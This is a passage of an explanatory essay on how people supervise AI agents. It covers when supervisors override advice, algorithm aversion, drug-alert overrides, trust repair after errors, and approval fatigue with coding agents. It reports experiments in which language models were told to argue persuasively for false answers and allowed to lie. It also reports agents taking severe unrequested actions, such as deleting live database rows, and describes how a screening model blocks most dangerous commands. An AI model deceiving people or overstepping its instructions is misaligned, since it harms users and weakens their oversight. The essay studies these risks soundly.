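Rejecting advice and dismissing a warning have opposite effects on the work. If the officer rejects an agent's recommendation to send a letter, the letter stays in the queue, but if she dismisses its warning that some dates are ambiguous, the work continues. Someone who dismisses every warning is therefore overruling the machine without intervening in its work.

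### Why more overrides can mean more mistakes

| | Supervisor follows the advice | Supervisor overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right result | Needless mistake |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error goes through | The supervisor catches the error |

Suppose an agent recommends sending arrears letters to 100 tenants, 90 of whom are in arrears. An officer can overrule the agent by holding back a letter. The table compares three officers.

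| Letters held back | Wrong letters stopped | Justified letters stopped | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| 30 | 8 | 22 | 76 |

The officer who holds back 30 letters catches the most errors but makes the fewest correct decisions overall. Each justified letter an officer stops cancels out the gain from stopping a wrong one, so overruling the advice raises accuracy only if more than half of the overruled advice is wrong.

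A wrong letter may do more harm than a delayed one, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge an officer by. Holding back 30 letters instead of 8 stops two more wrong letters and delays 20 more justified ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong letter does more than ten times as much harm as a delay. An employer who judged officers by how often they overruled the agent would favour the one who held back 30, however much harm a wrong letter did.

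### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray studied when people take over from automation. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In general, they used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when the reverse was true. Some leaned towards manual control regardless, and operators tended to stay with whichever mode they had been using.

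Two supervisors who trust an agent equally may treat it differently because one has more confidence in her own ability. A supervisor should take over when she would do better than the agent, but she decides by comparing her trust in the agent with her confidence in herself, and either can be wrong. A confident progress report can raise her trust without improving the work, and months of delegation can lower her self-confidence, perhaps justifiably, since her skills may have declined.

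A confident machine can also raise people's confidence in themselves, as Li, Yang and colleagues found when people guessed incomes. If a supervisor's trust and self-confidence both rise, Lee and Moray's rule doesn't predict whether she will override more or less. The rule also leaves out pausing the work to check it, which an agent's supervisor can usually do without believing she could do the job better herself.

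### Before and after people see a machine fail

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how seeing a machine make mistakes affects people's trust in it. In the first of five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using details from their applications. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were, some saw a statistical model's results for 15 students, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

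People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were better than theirs. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The pattern held when people predicted how US states ranked by airline passengers, where human forecasts had almost twice the model's error. It also held when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of people who saw both the model's results and the human results saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it.

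Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing human mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in human forecasts. Unrealistic expectations of the model can't fully explain this, because people expected too much of human forecasters too. In one airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and a person to rank 17 exactly right. The model managed about 6, and people managed about 2. In some of the studies, participants said people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which might explain why they forgave human errors more readily.

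Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people to estimate something, showed them advice and let them revise their estimate. The researchers then calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all of them received the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 for an algorithm and 149 for people. People also favored advice from algorithms when they forecast song rankings and romantic attraction.

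The two sets of results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants who had no experience of the model also preferred it, or were about equally willing to choose either forecaster.

People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing any past results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Even people who prefer algorithms to other advisers may give them too little weight. In another experiment, the algorithm averaged the estimates of 314 people, so participants should have adopted its answer in full. On average, they moved their estimates only about a third of the way towards it.

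The task also affects whether people prefer AI. *AI aversion or appreciation*, a 2025 review, pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not require personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI. They argue that this aversion is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it.

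Many agent sessions resemble Logg's experiments more than Dietvorst's, because a supervisor who reads only an agent's reports may go weeks without seeing it fail, even if it fails often. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Once a supervisor finds an error, she may start to reject sound work.

People may also accept an imperfect machine more readily if they can adjust its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people are willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. That could prevent needless overrides of a good agent, but a supervisor who has corrected a few words of a bad agent's letter might feel more comfortable sending it without having checked the arrears.

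### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

Doctors routinely overrule machines. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts. Depending on the study, from 3.2% to over 90% of the overrides were inappropriate.

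*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, covered more types of alert. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from individual studies.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
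| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The override rate is a poor measure of how good the decisions were. In two of the studies, clinicians overrode 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers judged 68% of those overrides appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. That is about 41 appropriate overrides per 100 alerts in the first study and 7 in the second. Each research team set its own criteria for appropriateness, so stricter reviewing may explain some of the gap. Even rare overrides can be mostly inappropriate. In one intensive-care study, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about older patients, and reviewers judged just 14% of those overrides appropriate.

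Most of the studies didn't examine what happened to patients. Five in Poly's review did, and all five found more drug-related harm when clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately. The reasons clinicians entered are little help in judging their decisions, because a doctor can select "will monitor", which was among the most common, without thinking about the alert.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that people always defer to machines. But they don't show that people readily stop a machine, because a doctor who dismisses an alert is carrying on with her own prescription. She is most like a supervisor who clicks past a warning so that an agent can keep working, much as users of coding tools may come to approve requests out of habit. For both the doctor and the supervisor, the easiest response is to let the current plan go ahead.

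### What false alarms and misses do to trust

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, a term Meyer uses more narrowly than usual, means taking no action while the alarm is silent. A person can do one without the other, for example by ignoring most alarms while assuming that silence means all is well.

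The table compares three invented versions of an agent to show why the distinction matters. Each version processes 1,000 payments, of which 50 contain an error, and flags any payment that looks suspicious.

| Version of the agent | Payments flagged | Flagged payments with an error | Unflagged payments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 40 errors and 10 sound payments | 50 | 80% | 1.1% |
| Flags 40 errors and 160 sound payments | 200 | 20% | 1.3% |
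| Flags 20 errors and 5 sound payments | 25 | 80% | 3.1% |

Adding 150 false alarms makes each flag a quarter as likely to be right but barely changes the error rate among unflagged payments. A supervisor then has good reason to take flags less seriously, but almost no new reason to inspect the other payments. If the agent instead misses more errors, its flags are as credible as before, but almost three times as many unflagged payments are wrong, which gives the supervisor good reason to inspect them.

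People's behaviour broadly follows this logic. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes how false alarms reduce compliance, the "cry-wolf" effect, while misses reduce reliance. But *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms also changed what people did when there was no alert, although misses did not change how they responded to alerts. People seem to treat false alarms as a sign that the whole system is poor.

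False alarms in hospitals may also lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who dismiss alerts automatically can miss the few that would prevent harm.

An agent that asks its supervisor about every small doubt risks the same result. But if it never asks, the supervisor may take its silence to mean that the work is sound. Problems the agent fails to raise should make her more watchful, but only if she finds out about them.

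### Answering when one knows, deferring when one doesn't

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, examined how people judge a language model's answers to hard questions. The researchers began with transcripts from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people using a model did better than either the model or people alone. That result had seemed to show that ordinary people could supervise a model by questioning it closely.

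Recchia and colleagues infer a less encouraging explanation from the transcripts: many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers found no such pattern on a reading test, where people had too little time to read the story and so could rarely know the answer themselves.

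A person who answers the questions she knows and accepts a model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if she finds no flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose she knows 20 of 100 answers, and the model is right 75% of the time on both those 20 questions and the other 80. She answers her 20 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 80, of which 60 are right. Together they score 80, compared with 75 for the model alone. But all 20 errors are on questions where she accepted the model's answer. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would add only one point to its score.

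The inference is plausible but indirect. Hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if people were trying to evaluate everything the model wrote.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and about half of them also saw the model argue for both possible answers. Those who did not see these arguments got 69% right, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who did see them got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

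For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own view, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

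GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants scored 74% without its suggestions and 73% with them, so despite their research they did no better than if they had accepted every suggestion. Any errors they caught were offset by correct answers they rejected.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many participants who found no contrary evidence treated that as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". After doing research, people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but the difference was too small to improve their decisions. Both experiments used old models and people without specialist knowledge, and experts might have found the errors.

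Wider evidence suggests overrides help most when the person is better at the task than the AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In that review, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI on their own, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

### Where a confident tone matters most

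If people overrule a machine mainly when they think they know better, supervisors will do it least often where they know least. They will also have the least evidence of their own there to weigh against the agent's tone. A bookkeeper who sees the wrong total for an account she manages can ignore the words "All payments matched", but someone who has never seen the account has little else to go on.

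The idea that tone matters more to less knowledgeable people remains an inference, because none of the override studies varied both an adviser's tone and people's knowledge. A supervisor who knows nothing about a task might defer to the agent whatever its tone, most likely when her only alternative is to supply her own answer. If she can check the agent's answer, tone can still make a large difference, as it did with the trivia questions in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where people could look up the answer. An agent's doubt can also mislead her, since low stated confidence leads people to reject correct advice.

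Experts can also misjudge a machine's advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the public because they rejected too much good advice.

We therefore can't argue that people intervene late because they generally defer to machines. A third of Logg's participants preferred their own estimate to an algorithm's before either had made a mistake, and doctors dismiss most of the alerts they see. The argument is stronger when a supervisor doesn't know the task and hasn't seen the agent fail.

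In one session, the same person can feel able to overrule a machine on one point and have little reason to question it on another. The housing officer remembered a tenant's payment, so she felt able to overrule the agent about that tenant, although she was wrong. She had no memory of how one file recorded its dates, so she had little reason to question the claim in an entry that the agent had normalised them.

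## How trust builds, breaks and is repaired after errors

Once the wrong letters have gone out, the housing officer knows that her agent can misread dates. It will merge new rent records next month, and she has to decide how closely to watch it. She can consider its performance before the error, the error itself and what the agent writes about the error afterwards, but these are not equally good evidence.

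### What a track record is worth

Suppose the agent had merged 20 sets of records correctly before the error, and that the officer knew nothing about it when she started. Statisticians often represent this kind of ignorance with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n tasks with f failures, the expected failure rate is then

(f + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The supervisor starts with an expected failure rate of 1/2. Twenty successes lower it to 1/22, or 4.5%, and a failure on the next task raises it to 2/23, or 8.7%. The agent would need 21 more successes to return to 4.5%, so it can be reasonable for trust to build slowly and break quickly. One correct task after the failure lowers the estimate only to 8.3%. A supervisor who stops checking more closely after one correct task, as can happen in long sessions, has relaxed too soon.

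The estimate is a poor guide to rare errors. An agent that makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 200 has a 90% chance of getting through 20 tasks without making it. The expected failure rate would fall to one in 1,000 only after 998 successes in a row. The formula also counts all failures equally, whether the agent misspells a name or deletes a database.

It also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. If the first 20 sets of records all put the month first, they show nothing about how the agent reads a file that puts the day first. For the same reason, Summer Yue's weeks of success with a small test inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle her real one.

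Finally, the officer has to know which tasks succeeded. If she would notice only half of the agent's failures, her expected failure rate after 20 tasks with no known failure is about 9.1%, slightly higher than after 21 fully checked tasks with one failure. If she would notice none, her estimate stays at 50% no matter how many tasks the agent completes.

### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record when nobody tells them which advice was right. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

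The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

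| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The general level differs between experiments because the last question was different. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to it. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

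With feedback, people followed a model with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the gap was between 48% and 38%, which could be due to chance. The third experiment gives the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two took place at different times.

Even people who received feedback trusted bad advisers too much. By the formula above, an adviser that has been wrong all four times should be right about one time in six, so on a two-choice question the other answer is more likely to be correct. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the answer of a model with that record, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

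A good record could also mislead people. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, so the 67% who followed the adviser with a perfect record gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Its four good answers were real evidence about the adviser, but the researchers had changed its instructions for the fifth question.

People also started with some trust in the AI, whereas the formula starts from ignorance. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. GPT-5 became less persuasive if people found out it had made mistakes. People may likewise trust a new agent more than it has earned, and continue to do so for as long as nobody checks its work.

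Part of that persuasiveness came from the conversation itself. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Without feedback, they switched to it 16% to 19% of the time, less than half as often as people who talked to the model.

People's prior knowledge gave them some protection. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that someone who was 90% confident was about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a true answer than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point.

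These were short quizzes, mostly with students, and the models were instructed to mislead. An ordinary agent doesn't usually defend a wrong answer deliberately. But a supervisor who reads only the agent's reports is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

### When the adviser backed down

The language models sometimes conceded, dropping the answer they were supposed to defend. In conversations that began with a disagreement, they persuaded people 71% of the time when they held their position and 8% when they conceded. The researchers did not decide at random which models would concede, so the difference is not strong evidence that persistence wins arguments.

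Almost every concession came from a model defending a false answer, and some false answers are harder to defend than others. One puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, accounted for 48% of the concessions. The model had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. Many people would probably have rejected that argument however firmly the model defended it.

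When defending false answers, models also conceded more often to people who disagreed at the outset (11.0%) than to people who agreed (2.6%), so people's resistance may have caused concessions as well as resulted from them. A low success rate is also almost inevitable after a concession, because the model has stopped recommending its assigned answer.

### Apology, denial, explanation and promise

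Trust repair is what a system says or does after an error to restore people's willingness to rely on it. In a review of work on robots, Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual forms. An apology accepts responsibility and expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame, an explanation gives the cause, and a promise commits the speaker to doing better.

Much of this research borrows from studies of people. For *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 business students a filmed interview with a tax accountant. Her former employer had allegedly caught her understating a client's income on a tax return, either on purpose or because she didn't know the rules. In some versions she apologised and said it would not happen again, and in others she denied responsibility and blamed office politics. Apologising generally repaired trust better when she was accused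 of incompetence, and denial did when she was accused of dishonesty.

The researchers think this happens because people treat one good performance as proof of ability, since an incompetent person could not have managed it, and so they can excuse a lapse. But people treat one dishonest act as proof of bad character, so admitting to it damages trust. In a second experiment, having apologized helped the accountant more than having denied the accusation if later evidence showed that she was guilty, while having denied it helped her more if the evidence showed that she was innocent.

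This reasoning carries over only partly to AI agents. An agent can do a hard task well and then fail at an easy one, so a single good performance proves less about it than about an accountant. People may also be unable to tell which kind of failure they are seeing. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people who had talked to the model that was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although it had been given such instructions.

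Explaining why a machine might err can restore people's reliance on it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

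Repeated errors weaken all four strategies. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and offered an apology, denial, explanation or promise (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023, *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*). By the third mistake, none of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. In work on attitudes to robots and trust repair, Esterwood and Robert also found that the success of a repair depended on a person's attitude to robots, most strongly after the second of three errors. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) argues that studies have neglected such differences between people, which could help explain why their results conflict.

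Language models apologise readily, and people prefer some kinds of apology to others. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave sexist career advice, invented a citation or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants compared three kinds of apology, two at a time: a bare "I'm sorry", an empathic one that dwelt on the harm, and one that explained the mistake. They generally preferred the explanation, but favoured the empathic apology when the advice was sexist and had no clear preference when the citation was invented.

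In all of these conversations, the chatbot then fixed the mistake and the fictional user was satisfied. The experiment therefore shows which apology people like after a successful correction, but not whether they would check the next citation. A clear account of a mistake can also be inaccurate, and the one Yue's agent gave may have been inaccurate.

### When a repair reaches people

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), the roboticists Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner gave people a robot guide in a virtual maze. People's self-reported trust was 53% lower after the robot guided them badly, and it closely matched whether they chose to use the robot again.

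The researchers had to abandon several kinds of robot failure after pilot tests because people took too long to recognise them. Some people followed the robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. People recognised the failure much more easily when the robot stopped in a corner. They may similarly take longer to notice a problem with an AI agent that keeps working than with one that stops.

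In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested ways to repair trust in a robot. The robot led people through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then went off, and people had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or follow the signs to a marked one about as far away. The robot was followed by 71% of those it had led directly, compared with 24% of those it had led by the roundabout route.

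An apology or promise in the meeting room, right after the detour, did not reliably change this. When the robot gave either one during the emergency, people followed it about as often as those it had guided well. The message "This exit is closer" had a similar effect, though it wasn't really true and nobody tried to verify it. The researchers suggest that a promise to do better "next time" is weak because there may be no next time, whereas "this time" refers to a choice the person already faces.

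The evidence about timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the difference between the early and late apology could have been due to chance. The team also excluded people who couldn't recall the robot's message. People who ran straight for the marked exit may not have read a message shown during the alarm, so excluding them could have made the late messages look more effective than they were.

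In another simulated evacuation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if the robot explained itself (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020).

A test in a real building gave a very different result, Georgia Tech (2016) reports in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A robot led 42 volunteers to a conference room, and researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The volunteers followed the robot towards an exit at the back of the building no matter how badly it had guided them before, even though it had not apologised. They questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

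The researchers suspect that the smoke and time pressure made the robot seem like an authority. Distrust of a machine on a screen didn't predict what people would do in the smoke. As Lee and See warn, trust does not completely determine reliance.

Robinette and colleagues advise a robot to wait and address its mistake when the person next has to decide whether to trust it. This is bad advice when someone is supervising an agent. She needs to hear about an error at once, while she can still limit the damage, even if an immediate admission doesn't restore her trust. And an apology that arrives with the next batch of letters, just as she is about to approve them, will influence her most when she has the least time to check whether it is justified.

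### Restored trust and warranted trust

Repair studies usually count a strategy as successful if trust returns towards its level before the error. Supervision depends on warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is at the task. Restored trust is not warranted if it was too high before the error, or if a message raised it without any improvement in the system.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, by Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), shows how far apart they can be. Participants ran a simulated hospital delivery service. For each delivery, they could send a robot alone or steer it themselves. A robot sent alone always had a 75% chance of success, and after every failure it offered one of four messages. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how each message affected trust:

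| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

By the usual standard, denial best preserves trust and a long explanation best repairs it, although the researchers warn against denials that deceive. Every failure in the experiment came with a message, so the experiment can't show that any of the four messages worked better than silence.

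The scoring suggests a different verdict. Participants gained 50 points when a robot sent alone succeeded, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 for steering it themselves. At 75% reliability, sending it alone earned an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

so they would have scored more by steering every time. Sending the robot alone pays only if it succeeds more than about 87% of the time. Yet people with high trust sent it alone in 91% to 100% of cases. Steering took more effort, which the points leave out, but on points alone the messages that kept trust high kept people making a losing choice. One of the long explanations said that a staff member had cleaned the robot's camera, "so this won't happen again". The robots went on failing a quarter of the time.

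The housing agent could do the same. Suppose that after the wrong letters it apologises, explains that it read day-first dates as month-first, and promises to check the format in future. The apology is prompt, specific and correct about the cause. But nobody changes the agent's instructions, and it begins next month's session with no record of the promise. It misreads the next day-first file in the same way and gives an equally good apology. A study that measured the officer's trust only after the first apology might have recorded a successful repair.

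Her overall estimate of the agent's failure rate would not have justified checking its work. With one failure in 21 tasks, the estimate is 8.7%. If an undetected error causes 100 minutes of rework, a ten-minute check saves 8.7 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. But the agent has read only one day-first file, and it got that one wrong. For such files alone, the same formula gives an expected failure rate of two in three, so a check saves about 67 minutes. One case is too little evidence for an exact figure, but nobody has removed the cause of the error, so she should check every day-first file. The error gives her much less reason to check other files.

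Only the explanation in the apology is useful, because it helps her work out where to look. A language model can write the regret and the promise whether or not anything has changed. She would learn more by giving the agent the old file again and checking whether 3 April still comes out as 4 March, which would mean the fault is still there.

An explanation can also restore trust that a system deserves. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was leading someone out of the building. Half of the players read only "I'm busy", and the other half learned the reason. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game, it recovered to 7.9 among players who knew the reason and 6.2 among those who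 didn't.

The robot had a good reason to refuse, so the fuller recovery of trust was arguably the more accurate one. But the players couldn't see the evacuation, and the same message would presumably have reassured them even if it were false. Their trust scores didn't measure whether the explanation was true, so the scores alone couldn't show whether the recovery was warranted.

### Distrust that outlasts the fault

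Trust-repair researchers reasonably reply to this criticism that distrust can be as badly matched to reliability as trust, and that people who stop using a system may never find out it has improved. The students in the camouflage experiment distrusted even reliable aids after seeing errors, and algorithm aversion shows a similar pattern. Esterwood points out that a robot may learn from a mistake but not get the chance to show it. His co-author Robert adds that workers who avoid the robot may do their own jobs worse as a result.

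Giving up an agent after it makes errors can waste a lot of time. Suppose that merging the records by hand takes the housing officer three hours a month, and that each of the agent's failures takes her 100 minutes to fix. At a failure rate of 8.7%, she loses an average of less than nine minutes a month to errors. If she can stop wrong letters from going out, she would lose far more time by giving up the agent than she does to its mistakes.

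Trust sometimes needs to rise after an error, but not every message that raises it is a good one. A fair test of a repair would give people both right and wrong output afterwards and count how often they rely on each. A good repair would lead them to accept more of the right output without accepting more of the wrong. By that standard, the explanations Dzindolet and colleagues gave were only partly successful, and the preferences Ashktorab and colleagues recorded don't show whether a repair is good.

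Webb and colleagues suggest that a team in an emergency may need only "satisficing" trust, enough to keep working together, and that not fully restoring trust may avoid the risk of overtrust. The officer can do something similar by letting the agent merge the files that put the month first, which it has always read correctly, and comparing the others with the bank records before any letter goes out.

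## Approvals, interruptions and missed errors in long agent sessions

The housing officer now plans to check some files closely and leave the rest to the agent, and she has to do this for hours at a time. Most of the evidence on whether people can sustain this comes from software developers, who started using agents early and whose tools record what they approve, refuse and interrupt.

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

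Many coding agents use approval prompts, where the supervisor must allow an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people read these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

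Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model screens each command, blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

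The testers may have approved actions carelessly because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Real users have more to lose, but they also fail to stop some seriously harmful actions. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined user sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, though people who choose different modes may also do different work. Because these were flagged sessions, neither figure measures how common such harm is overall.

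Dangerous commands are also rare in ordinary use, which makes skimming easier to defend. Suppose that one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and that each prompt takes ten seconds to read. A supervisor who reads them all spends about 2 hours 45 minutes for every dangerous command she finds. That is worthwhile if the command would delete a company's database, but not if it would delete a folder she could restore in a minute.

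People are better at catching unwanted actions when those actions are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved every action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. This doesn't contradict the 13.6% figure, because the participants had judged some examples beforehand and the day was too short for much fatigue, but it does show that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

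Another group in the same study set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 on average, compared with 18), but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, which suggests that fatigue isn't the whole problem.

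The drop from 17% to 5% probably reflects fading attention, as the research on complacency would predict. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts in an hour, so they may have made up more of the group that had seen 50 or more.

### Why an approval rate is hard to interpret

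Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither figure shows that people approve too much, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. As with drug alerts, we need to know which prompts people got wrong. The tester experiment is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer.

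Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. A plan is usually easier to understand than a shell command, and it arrives while the user still has a clear idea of what she wants. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the higher rejection rate for plans needn't mean that people are better at spotting danger in them than in commands.

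People also delegate less of the planning than of the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify the decisions in each and whether the user or the agent made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The housing agent's mistake concerned how to do the task. The officer could have read and approved a plan to "merge the records, match the payments and calculate the arrears" without learning how the agent would read a date.

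Many risky commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts.

People's own accounts of how they read permission requests are more reassuring than the experiment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may well read more carefully on their own projects than in a test, but they may also overestimate how carefully they read.

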